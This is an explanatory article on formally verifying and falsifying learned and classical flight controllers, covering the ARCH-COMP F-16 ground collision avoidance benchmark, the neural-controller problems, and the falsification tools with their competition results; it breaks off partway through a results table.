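# Verifying learned flight controllers: the F-16 ground collision avoidance model and the aircraft, quadrotor and spacecraft benchmarks of ARCH-COMP

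## What does it mean to verify a learned flight controller, and which benchmarks test it?

A flight controller is software that turns measurements of an aircraft's height, speed and orientation into commands for its engine and control surfaces. Engineers have usually built it from equations whose behaviour they can analyse. A learned flight controller replaces some or all of those equations with a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers. A training program tunes these numbers by imitating an existing controller or by trial and error in simulation, so nobody writes down the rule that the network ends up following. Verifying such a controller means proving mathematically that the aircraft it steers will meet a stated requirement from every starting state in a stated range.

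Research groups have written software tools that attempt these proofs. ARCH-COMP, the yearly competition of the workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems, gives the tools a common set of problems. Hybrid systems mix smooth motion with sudden switches, as when an autopilot changes mode. Six of the problems concern flight or space: an F-16 fighter recovering from a dive, two aircraft on converging courses, a simplified airplane, a rotating rigid body, a quadrotor drone, and a spacecraft closing on another.

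### One aircraft, worked through

An invented aircraft that moves only up and down can introduce most of the field's vocabulary. Its state is its height h, in metres, and its vertical speed v, in metres per second. The *plant* is the physical system under control, in this case the aircraft. The differential equations h′ = v and v′ = u describe the plant, where the prime means "rate of change" and u is the upward acceleration that the controller commands.

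The controller reads v once a second. It commands an upward acceleration of 2 m/s² if the aircraft is descending and none otherwise. Each command stays in force until the next reading, which is called *sample-and-hold*. The plant and controller running together form the *closed loop*, in which each command changes the state and the new state determines the next command.

With a neural network N in place of the simple rule, a state x of any size and a sampling period T, the closed loop is

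x′(t) = f(x(t), u(t)), where u(t) = N(x(kT)) for kT ≤ t < (k+1)T.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes this sampled architecture for the competition's neural-controller problems. The sampling period is 0.1 seconds for the quadrotor and 1 second for the spacecraft.

Whether the controller is modelled with sampling can change the verification result. One of the four tools in that category, immrax, supports only continuous feedback, in which the network updates its command at every instant. On the problem of balancing a single pendulum, which is not a flight problem, immrax found that the controller violates its requirement. The other three tools kept the sample-and-hold and proved that the same network meets it. Both results can be correct because the tools analysed two different closed loops.

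The invented aircraft example still needs a range of starting states, the *initial set*, and a property to check, the *specification*. The aircraft can start between 100 and 120 metres up, descending at 18 to 20.2 m/s, and its height must stay above zero for 15 seconds. The *reachable set* is every combination of height and speed that the closed loop can reach from those starts. This plant is simple enough to check by hand. An aircraft descending at speed s loses s²/4 metres before it levels out. From 120 metres at 18 m/s, it loses 81 metres and levels out at 39 metres. From 100 metres at 20.2 m/s, it needs 102 metres to level out, so it hits the ground.

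### Verified, falsified, unknown

A verification tool can return three answers: the system satisfies the specification, the system violates it, or the tool cannot tell (Abate, Althoff and colleagues, *The ARCH-COMP Friendly Verification Competition for Continuous and Hybrid Systems*).

*Falsified* is the easiest to understand. It takes only one run that breaks the specification, such as the run from 100 metres at 20.2 m/s. *Verified* requires much more, because the claim covers infinitely many starts. A short calculation proves it for the reduced set, in which the invented aircraft never starts faster than 19.9 m/s. The aircraft then loses at most just over 99 metres of height, so every start clears the ground by about a metre or more.

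Simulation can deliver the first kind of answer but not the second. Suppose an engineer skips the algebra and simulates 100 random starts from the original set. Less than half a percent of that set leads to a crash, so there is about a 63% chance that all 100 runs recover, even though the aircraft can hit the ground. More runs would improve the odds of finding a crash, but no finite number of runs covers a continuous range, and without the algebra nobody knows how small the dangerous corner is, or whether one exists. Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues (2018), in *Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers*, make the same point about the easiest problem they pose, an engine controller with only two variables. Because the model is nonlinear, they say, sampling starting values is probably not enough to guarantee that no violation exists.

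A failing simulation does not by itself prove a violation. A computer simulates a differential equation in small approximate steps, so a run that barely touches the ground in simulation might miss it in the exact solution. CORA, one of the tools in the neural category, therefore treats a failing simulation only as a candidate. It encloses the suspect run in a computed set that accounts for the numerical error, and reports a violation if the enclosed run still breaks the specification. Abate and colleagues note that an outside checker can still rarely confirm a violating run exactly, because the exact states along it would almost surely involve irrational numbers.

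A tool can return "unknown" because, for all but the simplest plants, it cannot compute the reachable set exactly. Instead, it computes an *over-approximation*, a set that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set and is usually larger. If this set stays clear of the ground, no aircraft can crash. If it touches the ground, the result is inconclusive, because the part that touches may lie outside the reachable set. In the reduced example, the true margin is about a metre, so a tool whose computed set reached a metre and a half too low would return "unknown" for an aircraft that never crashes. A tool also returns "unknown" if it runs out of time.

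A neural network makes the surplus harder to control. The hand calculation worked because the braking acceleration was a constant 2 m/s². A network's command varies with its reading, so at every sample the tool has to bound the network's output over a whole set of possible readings and pass that bound through the plant equations. The next period then starts from the result, including its surplus. For the quadrotor, the tool repeats this 50 times in five seconds of flight.

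A verified result holds only for the equations in the model, the initial set and the stated duration. The flight problems in the neural category cover between 2 and 40 seconds of simulated time. The proof does not cover what an aircraft does after the stated duration, or from a start just outside the initial set.

### How ARCH-COMP works

ARCH-COMP began in 2017, and its organisers call it a friendly competition. Participants choose the problems by consensus, tune their own tools for each one and submit code that others can inspect. The participants in each category then write a joint report. EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026), which lists that year's papers online, has reports for six categories, which differ by type of plant or by method.

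The reports do not rank the tools. Sasaki and colleagues say they aim to give an overview of existing methods, and the abstracts for the piecewise constant, linear and nonlinear categories also disclaim any ranking. Abate and colleagues say the workshop audience votes separately for tools it finds impressive. They also acknowledge that the proper way to use many of these tools "remains expert knowledge", so a verdict of "verified" shows what a tool achieves when its developers tune it, and a newcomer using default settings may get less.

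Two ARCH-COMP categories are relevant to flight controllers. The first, AINNCS (Artificial Intelligence and Neural Network Control Systems), has run since 2019 and covers closed-loop systems with neural network controllers. In 2026, four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted 12 problems on the same server. These tools look for proofs that hold for the whole set of initial states, but they also report violations when they find them.

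Tools in the falsification category look only for violations. They run a model repeatedly, searching for starting states or input signals that break a requirement. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* that the searches typically follow a *robustness value*, a number for how far a run is from breaking the requirement. For the invented aircraft, this could be the lowest height in a run, which is 39 for the gentlest start and about minus 2 for the worst. A search that keeps lowering this number reaches the dangerous corner much faster than random sampling does. If it finds no violation within the limit, which is 1,500 simulations per attempt in 2026, that doesn't prove that none exists. Khandait and colleagues also decline to name a winner, partly because the tools work so differently and not all of them support every problem.

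VNN-COMP, the Verification of Neural Networks Competition, is separate from ARCH-COMP and checks networks in isolation, with no plant or feedback. A typical problem is to determine whether every input in a given range produces an output in a required range. Sasaki and colleagues call the two competitions complementary, and the invented aircraft shows why checking the network alone is not enough. Suppose someone proves that a network always commands at least 1.5 m/s² upward while the aircraft descends. From a descent speed of 19.9 m/s, this guarantees only that the aircraft levels out within 132 metres, and the aircraft may have started at an altitude of 100 metres. However, verifying the closed loop limits how large the network can be. The controllers in the 2026 neural category have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, smaller than some networks that tools can analyse in isolation.

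### Where each flight problem belongs, and who made it

The F-16 model has no neural network, though people often mistake it for one of the neural-controller problems. Heidlauf and colleagues built its controller from classical regulators and a short list of flight modes with rules for switching between them. In 2026 it is in the falsification category, where tools search for crashes.

The F-16 model is easily mistaken for one with a neural controller because two other models in the falsification category do have them. One controller positions a levitating magnet, and the other balances a steam condenser. Some of the search tools also train neural networks, to stand in for a slow model or to choose the next input to try, but those networks are not part of the F-16's controller.

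The five flight problems in the neural category come from several hands:

- **VerticalCAS** is a closed-loop variant of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for civil aviation that tells pilots to climb or descend. Sasaki and colleagues credit it to work by Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer.
- **Airplane** comes from a set of examples that Amir Maleki and Chelsea Sidrane, then at Stanford University, wrote for the 2020 competition. Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2020), in *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report*, list it and VerticalCAS among that year's additions.
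- **Attitude Control** takes its equations from a 2004 paper on control design by Prajna, Parrilo and Rantzer, and its network learned by imitating the controller in that paper.
- **Quadrotor** uses equations from a 2008 technical report by Randal Beard.
- **Docking** builds on a spacecraft environment that Umberto Ravaioli and colleagues published in 2022 for reinforcement learning, which is training by reward.

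| Benchmark | Category in 2026 | Neural controller? | Who made it, or its source | What must hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | Falsification | No | Heidlauf, Collins and Bolender (Air Force Research Laboratory), Bak (Safe Sky Analytics) | Altitude stays above zero for 15 s |
| VerticalCAS | Neural controllers | Yes | Julian and Kochenderfer | No near mid-air collision during ten one-second steps |
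| Airplane | Neural controllers | Yes | Maleki and Sidrane | Sideways position and three angles stay within bounds for 2 s |
| Attitude Control | Neural controllers | Yes | Equations and imitated controller from Prajna, Parrilo and Rantzer | The body avoids an unsafe set of states for 3 s |
| Quadrotor | Neural controllers | Yes | Equations from Beard | The drone reaches a narrow altitude band and stays there, within a 5 s horizon |
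| 2D Spacecraft Docking | Neural controllers | Yes | Environment from Ravaioli and colleagues | Speed stays under a limit that tightens with approach, for 40 s |

The F-16 model is the only clearly military problem of the six. The aircraft is a fighter, and three of the model's four authors worked at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. However, Heidlauf and colleagues state that their code has no connection to the code or methods of the collision-avoidance system used on real F-16s.

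It is less clear whether the docking problem also came out of the Air Force laboratory, because Sasaki and colleagues cite Ravaioli's paper without giving its authors' employers. Defence money does support the competition itself, as Abate and colleagues acknowledge grants from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. Those grants pay for some of the organising and the tools, but they do not make the quadrotor or the simplified airplane a weapons problem.

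None of the 12 neural-controller problems in the 2026 edition involves missile guidance. Besides the five flight problems, there are a car's cruise control, a simple car model steering to a target, a cart steadied by a rotating weight, three pendulum-balancing tasks and a robot avoiding an obstacle. The 2025 edition used the same 12. The 2020 edition had seven problems, which Johnson and colleagues list in full, and none involves missile guidance. It is unclear whether any of the category's other five editions, 2019 and 2021 to 2024, included a missile problem. For 2019 and 2021 to 2023, Abate and colleagues give only the number of problems, between five and ten a year.

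## What does the F-16 ground collision avoidance benchmark contain?

The F-16 model simulates a computer taking over a fighter whose pilot cannot respond. In a hard turn, blood drains from the pilot's brain, and a pilot who passes out while turning towards the ground may have only seconds before hitting it. The computer rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it out of the dive. Heidlauf and colleagues published the simulation code in MATLAB and Python. Their final problem is to check whether this recovery can be guaranteed.

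The F-16 benchmark was designed to be harder than the problems verification researchers were used to. Earlier studies often treated an aircraft as a single moving point, or made it follow a Dubins path, a route of straight lines and turns with a limit on how tight a turn can be. In the F-16 model, unlike these simpler ones, the nose can point away from the direction of travel and the engine lags behind the throttle.

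The model has three layers. The bottom layer is the aircraft. Above it, an *inner loop* moves the control surfaces to produce a requested motion, such as a certain roll rate. At the top, an *outer loop* sets the sequence of motions to request.

### The aircraft

Thirteen variables describe the plant, which is the aircraft with its engine. The inner loop adds three more.

| Group | Variables | Meaning |
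|---|---|---|
| Motion through the air | Vt, α, β | Air speed; angle of attack (how far the nose points above the direction of travel); sideslip (how far it points to one side) |
| Orientation | φ, θ, ψ | Roll, pitch and yaw angles |
| Rotation | P, Q, R | Roll, pitch and yaw rates |
| Position | pn, pe, alt | Distance north, distance east, altitude |
| Engine | pow | Engine power, which lags behind the throttle |
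| Inner loop | three integrators | Accumulated errors in upward acceleration, roll rate and side motion |

The plant has thirteen equations. Twelve are the standard ones for a rigid body that moves and turns freely, with three each for forces, moments (turning effects), orientation and position. The thirteenth models the engine lag. The aircraft's four inputs are the throttle, ailerons, elevator and rudder. The ailerons control roll, the elevator controls pitch and the rudder controls yaw.

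Aerospace engineers usually measure the forces on an aircraft rather than calculate them from its exact shape. They put the aircraft or a scale model in a wind tunnel, measure lift, drag and moments at many angles of attack and sideslip, and record the results in tables. The simulation interpolates between the table entries. Engineers have characterised the F-16 this way since the 1970s, and Heidlauf and colleagues took their equations from a standard textbook by Stevens and Lewis.

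For simplicity, the model also assumes a flat Earth and leaves out sensors and actuators, so the controller always knows the exact state and the control surfaces respond at once. Heidlauf and colleagues list sensor and actuator models among the possible improvements.

### The inner loop

The F-16's designers made it slightly unstable so that it could manoeuvre more quickly. Without control, it oscillates more and more widely once it leaves steady flight. Pilots therefore fly it "by wire", meaning that they request a motion and a computer works out how to move the control surfaces.

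The benchmark's version of this computer uses two linear-quadratic regulators. A linear regulator multiplies the state's deviation from a target, x, by a fixed matrix K to get the control command, u = −Kx. A linear-quadratic regulator uses the K that minimises

∫ (xᵀWx + uᵀSu) dt,

where the matrix W sets the penalty for deviating and S the penalty for using the controls. A standard calculation finds this K, provided that the plant is linear (x′ = Ax + Bu). The F-16 is not linear, so Heidlauf and colleagues picked one condition of steady flight, called a trim point, and designed the regulators for a linear approximation of the aircraft around it. Near the trim point, up-and-down motion and sideways motion barely affect each other, so each gets its own regulator. One uses the angle of attack and pitch rate to move the elevator. The other uses the sideslip, roll rate and yaw rate to move the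 ailerons and rudder.

The two regulators take three commands from the outer loop: an upward acceleration, a roll rate, and a combined measure of sideways acceleration and yaw. The third command is zero in all standard manoeuvres because pilots dislike sliding sideways. For each command, an integrator adds up the difference between the commanded value and the actual one over time. The sum and the resulting correction keep growing while a difference remains. These three sums are the last three of the 16 variables.

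Heidlauf and colleagues left out gain scheduling, a common refinement in which engineers design a separate K at many trim points and the computer blends them as speed and altitude change. The benchmark uses one pair of regulators, designed around steady flight, for all conditions, including recovery from a steep dive.

The inner loop runs continuously, unlike the sample-and-hold controllers in ARCH-COMP's neural category. Its integrators are described by differential equations, as the aircraft is, so a tool has to analyse all 16 variables together.

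### The recovery logic

For the ground collision problem, the outer loop is a short list of flight modes, called a state machine:

1. Wait for a short delay.
2. Roll until the wings are level.
3. Pull up at 5 g until the nose is above the horizon.
4. Return control to the pilot.

The aircraft has to roll before it pulls up because lift acts along its own "up" direction. At a 45-degree bank, part of a 5-g pull turns the aircraft sideways, and if it were upside down, the same pull would steepen the dive. The layers exchange only a few commands, so a researcher can replace one layer and keep the others. Some researchers have used learned controllers with this model.

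### Three levels of difficulty

Heidlauf and colleagues set problems at three levels, each with a series of cases with gradually wider starting conditions. They did not expect tools to start with all 16 variables.

In the engine control cases, only air speed and engine power change, and a simple controller sets the throttle in proportion to the gap between the current and target speeds. The settling-time specification requires the aircraft to come within 5% of the target speed within 60 seconds. In case 1A, the aircraft starts at 10,000 feet and 1,000 feet per second (ft/s), with a target between 1,200 and 1,220 ft/s. In case 1H, the altitude, starting speed and target all vary over wide ranges.

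Some of these cases are far from ordinary flying. Case 1E has a target speed of about 2,200 ft/s at 20,000 feet, more than twice the speed of sound at that height. To come within 5% of that speed in a minute, the aircraft must gain about 1,090 ft/s, an average acceleration of more than half a g. Heidlauf and colleagues simulated one run from this case, and it met the specification, though this is better evidence about the two equations than about how F-16s are flown.

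The longitudinal control problem has seven variables. The aircraft can climb, descend and pitch, but it cannot roll or yaw. The outer loop is designed to hold a set altitude. The specification requires the g-load, the force on the pilot as a multiple of normal weight, to stay between −2 and 9. Beyond those limits, the airframe may be damaged and need a long inspection. Too much positive load drains blood from the brain, and a large negative load forces blood into the head and eyes.

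The altitude controller breaks the lower load limit if the aircraft has too much height to lose. In the example plotted by Heidlauf and colleagues, the load falls below −2 g half a second into the run. The starting altitudes in the first cases are close to the target. In case 2I, for instance, the aircraft flies at 560 ft/s and has to descend only 50 to 60 feet. F-16 pilots who want to lose height quickly roll upside down and pull back on the stick, which keeps the load positive. The seven-variable model has no roll, so its controller can only push the nose down.

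In the full recovery problems, which have 16 variables, the aircraft starts in a dive and the recovery logic has to pull it out. The main specification requires altitude to stay at or above zero, and further limits check that the aircraft remains within the range where the model is valid. Heidlauf and colleagues wrote 26 cases for this level. Cases 3A to 3P repeat the earlier problems on the full model, and the last ten vary the dive and the aircraft.

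| Case | What varies |
|---|---|
| 3Q | Starting altitude from 3,600 to 3,700 feet; centre of gravity by ±5% |
| 3R | As 3Q, with roll angle from 0 to 45 degrees |
| 3S | As 3R, with the nose between 72 and 108 degrees down |
| 3T | As 3S, with centre of gravity by ±25% |
| 3U | Centre of gravity by ±5%; six aerodynamic coefficients by ±40% |
| 3V | 3U combined with 3R |
| 3W | 3U combined with 3S |
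| 3X | Six aerodynamic coefficients by ±40% |
| 3Y | Six aerodynamic coefficients by ±45% |
| 3Z | Three moment coefficients by ±55% |

Moving the centre of gravity backwards makes the aircraft less stable, and the regulators still use the K designed for its normal position. The six coefficients scale the aerodynamic forces and moments along the aircraft's three axes. Heidlauf and colleagues vary them because the wind tunnel tables are approximations and the true values also depend on what the aircraft is carrying. A proof for case 3U would therefore cover a range of slightly different F-16s.

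### The default dive, by hand

Unless otherwise specified, the aircraft in the last ten cases starts at 3,600 feet and 540 ft/s, banked 45 degrees, with its nose 72 degrees below the horizon.

If the aircraft travelled exactly where its nose points, it would lose height at 540 × sin 72°, or about 514 ft/s, and reach the ground in 3,600 / 514, or about 7 seconds.

The next quantity is the height that the pull-up uses. Let γ be the angle of the flight path, which is −72 degrees at the start and zero in level flight. Let V be the speed, g the acceleration of gravity (32.2 ft/s²), and n the load in g, counted so that level flight is 1. The lift bends the path upwards with acceleration ng, while gravity bends it downwards with g cos γ. The height h and the path angle therefore change as

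h′ = V sin γ and γ′ = g(n − cos γ)/V.

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time:

dh/dγ = (V²/g) · sin γ / (n − cos γ).

If V and n stay constant, integrating from −72 degrees to level flight gives

height lost = (V²/g) · ln[(n − cos 72°)/(n − 1)].

For n = 5, V²/g is about 9,060 feet and the logarithm is ln(4.691/4), about 0.159, so the aircraft loses about 1,440 feet in the pull-up. That leaves 2,160 feet for the delay and the roll, and the aircraft falls that far in about 4.2 seconds. The pull-up takes about 5 seconds, so even an aircraft that used all 2,160 feet before pulling up would level out about 9 seconds after the start, well within the 15 seconds that ARCH-COMP checks.

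The 4.2 seconds is an estimate and not a guarantee, because the calculation idealises the flight in several ways:

- **Constant speed.** In a 72-degree dive, gravity alone adds about 31 ft/s every second. Drag works against it, especially during a 5-g pull. The height lost grows with the square of the speed, so a pull-up that begins 10% faster costs about 300 feet more.
- **Instant 5 g.** The inner loop needs time to build up the load. Each half-second of waiting costs roughly 250 feet.
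- **Nose and path aligned.** The aircraft starts with an angle of attack of about 2 degrees, so its path is slightly steeper than its nose. This adds about 45 feet to the cost.
- **A clean roll.** The calculation assumes that the path stays straight until the wings are level, and that the wings then stay level throughout the pull.

Even so, by the formula, the harder cases quickly use up the margin. The table gives results for the steeper dives in case 3S and for a weaker pull, all starting at 3,600 feet and 540 ft/s.

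| Dive and pull | Height lost in pull-up | Time left for delay and roll |
|---|---|---|
| 72 degrees down, 5 g | 1,440 ft | 4.2 s |
| 90 degrees down, 5 g | 2,020 ft | 2.9 s |
| 108 degrees down, 5 g | 2,570 ft | 2.0 s |
| 72 degrees down, 3 g | 2,690 ft | 1.8 s |

At 108 degrees the nose has gone past straight down, so the pull-up must first bring it back through vertical. The 3-g row is a pessimistic estimate for the cases with coefficients 40% too low, because it assumes that a wing producing 60% of its normal force delivers only 60% of the requested load. In practice the integrator would keep raising the angle of attack to make up the shortfall, as long as there was time and the wing could still produce more lift.

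As a further problem, Heidlauf and colleagues suggest finding the exact boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states. The formula gives one point on this boundary. At 540 ft/s and 72 degrees down, with the wings level, an idealised pull-up has to start above about 1,440 feet. The full boundary depends on all 16 variables. A computer that had the full boundary could wait to take over until the aircraft was about to cross it.

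### Why a tool cannot do the same calculation

The hand calculation works because it models the aircraft with two equations and a constant load. A proof for the benchmark has to cover the full equations, which have several features that make them hard to analyse.

The wind tunnel tables make the F-16 model harder to verify. The model interpolates linearly between table entries, so the forces are continuous but their rates of change jump at every entry. Many tools that compute reachable sets approximate the plant with smooth curves and use its derivatives to bound the error. With the tables, these tools must split the set wherever it crosses an entry or accept a much looser bound. Heidlauf and colleagues therefore offer a second version that replaces the aerodynamic tables with smooth polynomials Eugene Morelli fitted to F-16 data. The polynomials are easier to analyse but give slightly different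 forces, so a proof for this version does not carry over to the version with tables.

The engine and the atmosphere add more breaks. The engine has its own tables and behaves differently above 70% throttle, where the afterburner becomes active. Its performance also depends on the Mach number, the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound, which varies with air temperature. In the model, temperature falls linearly with altitude up to about 36,000 feet and then stays constant. Case 1G has starting altitudes from 20,000 to 40,000 feet, so even this two-variable problem includes that change.

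The recovery logic changes the commands abruptly. The aircraft leaves the roll mode when its wings are level, and different starting states reach that condition at different times, so part of the reachable set may already be pulling up while the rest is still rolling. A tool has to follow both parts, then either merge them, which makes the set larger, or keep them separate, which takes more time.

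An unstable airframe also tends to make an over-approximation grow, because the extra states it includes lie near the real ones, and nearby states drift apart without a controller. The regulators counteract this, but only if the tool tracks how the surface positions depend on the state. A tool that bounded the aircraft and the controller separately would lose this dependence, and its set could grow until it included states at ground level.

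The standard equations for roll and yaw angles divide by the cosine of the pitch angle, which is zero when the nose points straight down. Case 3S covers pitch angles from 72 to 108 degrees down, so it includes that point. A tool that works directly with these equations cannot enclose the whole of 3S, whatever the controller does, and would need another way of describing orientation. Heidlauf and colleagues do not discuss this difficulty.

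Finally, the analysis gets harder as more quantities vary. In case 3Q only the altitude and the centre of gravity are uncertain at the start, while case 3W has ten uncertain quantities: altitude, roll, pitch, the centre of gravity and six coefficients. Cutting each of the ten ranges in half gives 1,024 pieces to analyse, and cutting each into four gives more than a million. The imperial units and the mix of degrees and radians do not make the mathematics harder, but they make mistakes more likely when someone translates the model into a tool's own language.

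Most of this matters much less when a program searches for crashes, because the program only has to run the simulation and check the altitude.

### The system on real F-16s

Real F-16s carry a system that does the same job, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. The Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed it over nearly three decades, and the US Air Force has used it since 2014. It is meant to prevent "controlled flight into terrain", in which an undamaged aircraft crashes into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

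The system runs in the background and compares the aircraft's predicted path with stored terrain data. According to an Edwards AFB news story, the recovery begins as soon as the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The aircraft rolls abruptly upright and pulls a nominal 5 g until it is sure to clear the ground. The recovery starts automatically, and pilots can override it.

The late start is deliberate. *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)* (Suplisson, 2015) describes the requirement as a recovery that is both aggressive and timely, meaning a very agile manoeuvre at the last second. Suplisson notes that a single pre-planned roll and pull suits fighters but not transports, tankers or bombers, which cannot climb as hard. By the pull-up formula, an aircraft limited to 2 g would lose about 4,760 feet in the benchmark's default dive,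 more than its starting height.

The benchmark follows the general shape of this manoeuvre but uses none of the real system's code, and its state machine has no terrain data or prediction step. A crash in the benchmark is therefore not evidence of a fault in Auto GCAS, and the benchmark's controller can't be judged by Auto GCAS's record.

Sources differ on how many aircraft and pilots the system has saved. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that the head of the company's Israeli branch said "at least" the same numbers when she announced the contract. Heidlauf and colleagues counted six aircraft and seven lives at the start of 2018.

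The laboratory and the manufacturer do not date their totals, so one may be older than the other. Counting rules can also differ. For the F-22, which has its own version of the system, the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves and Lockheed Martin counts one, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. Lockheed Martin told the magazine that its number follows Department of Defense guidance.

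The benchmark starts the F-16 at an altitude of 3,600 feet. For comparison, Popular Science reports that when collision avoidance software saved two F-16s over Nevada in 2020, it took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots had passed out.

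## Can tools find a crash in the F-16 model, or rule one out?

Tools find crashes fairly easily in the competition's F-16 problem. In 2026, even random guessing found one in each of ten attempts, after an average of 147 simulations. Ruling out crashes is much harder. The falsification tools do not try to prove that crashes are impossible, and the one tool that estimates how common crashes are gave an estimate of zero, although the other tools repeatedly found crashes in the same problem.

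### The dive that the competition uses

The falsification category uses a single problem derived from the full F-16 model: the aircraft starts in a dive, and its altitude must stay above zero for 15 seconds. Khandait and colleagues let the tools vary three starting angles:

| Starting angle | Range | In degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Roll | 0.2π to 0.2833π | banked 36 to 51 |
| Pitch | −0.4π to −0.35π | nose 72 to 63 below the horizon |
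| Yaw | −0.375π to −0.125π | heading −67.5 to −22.5 |

In the F-16 problem, a tool chooses only three numbers, and the equations determine the rest of the flight. In the category's car problems, by contrast, a tool chooses throttle and brake settings throughout the run.

The tools search a three-dimensional box of starting roll, pitch and yaw, but only roll and pitch affect whether the aircraft crashes. The model has a flat Earth without terrain, and its aerodynamic forces, regulators and recovery logic do not depend on compass heading. Two runs that differ only in starting yaw therefore have the same altitude at every moment.

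Khandait and colleagues do not give the starting altitude or speed. The original model's default dive starts at 3,600 feet and 540 ft/s, and the competition probably uses a more dangerous start. The competition's steepest start has the same pitch angle as the default dive, so by the idealised pull-up formula, an aircraft starting at the default altitude and speed would crash only if the delay, the roll and the build-up of load together took longer than about 4.2 seconds. If they took two seconds, a crash would require a start below about 2,470 feet at 540 ft/s, or a speed above about 680 ft/s at 3,600 feet. These figures are only a guide to what the model files contain.

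In the default dive, no 5-g recovery can save an aircraft below about 1,440 feet. A crash in the competition's problem may therefore mean either that the recovery logic wasted time or that the problem starts the aircraft too low, and the published results don't show which.

### How the lowest altitude guides the search

Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out the standard rules for calculating a robustness value. At a single instant, the requirement "altitude above zero" scores the altitude itself. "Always, for 15 seconds" takes the lowest score in that period. The robustness value of a run is therefore

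ρ = minimum of alt(t) over 0 ≤ t ≤ 15.

A negative ρ means a crash, and a ρ of zero is inconclusive under these rules (Koll, Rosulek and Abbas, 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic*).

The search then runs in a loop:

1. Pick a roll, pitch and yaw angle from the allowed ranges.
2. Simulate 15 seconds of flight, recording the altitude every 0.01 seconds.
3. Take the lowest recorded altitude as ρ.
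4. If ρ is negative, stop and report the three angles.
5. Otherwise, use the values of ρ so far to pick three new angles, and return to step 2.

Recording the altitude at intervals reduces accuracy very little. An aircraft that recovers has no vertical speed at its lowest point, and in a 5-g pull it accelerates upwards at about 129 ft/s². The true minimum is at most 0.005 seconds from a recorded point, so the recorded minimum is too high by less than a hundredth of a foot. This bound doesn't include errors in the simulation itself.

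The pull-up formula shows why the lowest altitude is a useful guide for the search. Suppose the aircraft starts at 2,400 feet and 540 ft/s, and the pull begins after two seconds. With the nose 63 degrees down, the lowest altitude is about 280 feet. At 67.5 degrees it is about 100 feet, and at 72 degrees it is about minus 70 feet, which means a crash. The first few runs might all avoid a crash, but their lowest altitudes would still fall by about 39 feet for each degree the dive steepens. A larger bank angle should also lower them, because the aircraft takes longer to roll upright while it falls at some 500 ft/s. A search that follows both trends ends up at the steepest dive and largest bank angle in its range.

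In real problems, ρ is seldom this smooth, because the minimum in its formula creates kinks and the aircraft's mode switches can create jumps. Most falsification tools therefore avoid derivatives and use only the values of ρ at the points they have tried.

### How the tools choose the next start

Khandait and colleagues include uniform random sampling as a baseline, which draws each start independently from the ranges and uses ρ only to check for a crash. A tool designed to search more intelligently should need fewer simulations.

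Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the values of ρ seen so far. For any untried start, the Gaussian process gives a predicted ρ and an uncertainty. The optimiser picks a start where the prediction is low or the uncertainty is high, simulates it, and updates the model. ConBO-LS, the entry from the Ψ-TaLiRo toolbox, was designed for models with several requirements. The F-16 problem has only one, so there ConBO-LS reduces to ordinary Bayesian optimisation. It samples 100 starts before the guided steps begin.

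A tool can also search a faster approximation of the aircraft simulation, called a surrogate. ARIsTEO runs the original simulation once, fits a simple linear model to the result, and searches that model for a crash. It then runs the original simulation from the starting state that led to the crash. If the aircraft recovers, ARIsTEO uses the new run to refit the surrogate and searches again. The method was built for models that take hours to simulate, where a thousand trials on a surrogate take less time than one run of the original. The surrogate models how outputs depend on input signals, but the F-16 problem has no input signals, and Khandait and colleagues do not explain how ARIsTEO adapts to this.

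FReaK, which took part in 2025 but not in 2026, uses a more elaborate surrogate. It applies an idea from Koopman operator theory, transforming the state into up to 20 new variables whose dynamics are approximately linear. It can compute a reachable set for the resulting linear model, and an optimisation solver finds the run in that set with the lowest ρ. FReaK then simulates this run on the original model.

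ATheNA adds an engineer's hunch. Its developers write a second score by hand for each problem, after studying the model, and the tool minimises a weighted average of the two:

fitness = w × (automatic score) + (1 − w) × (hand-written score).

For the F-16, the weight w is 0.5, and the hand-written score rewards a large starting roll and a more negative starting pitch, which points the nose further down. The tool lowers the fitness by simulated annealing. It steps from the current start to a nearby one, always accepts an improvement, and sometimes accepts a worse start so that it can escape a local minimum.

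GLLMPro, which joined the category in 2026, uses a language model to suggest inputs. It prompts OpenAI's GPT-5 with the requirement, a description of the inputs and the history of ρ, and GPT-5 returns up to eight candidates at a time. GLLMPro discards duplicates and candidates outside the allowed ranges, then simulates the rest.

GLLMPro has no F-16 result because its team submitted results only for the version of the competition that fixes the format of the input signals. The F-16 benchmark has no input signals, so the two versions are the same for it, and Khandait and colleagues list it only under the other version. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues did try a language model on the F-16, using a separate tool called LLM-Falsifier. One of them, Stanley Bak, also co-wrote the F-16 model.

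### The results

Each tool has ten attempts at a problem, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. The table gives the number of attempts that found a crash, then the mean and median number of simulations those attempts needed. The 2025 figures come from the *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025).

| Method | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling | not run | 10 of 10; mean 147.0, median 141 |
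| ARIsTEO (linear surrogate) | 10 of 10; mean 171.9, median 158 | 10 of 10; mean 45.9, median 33 |
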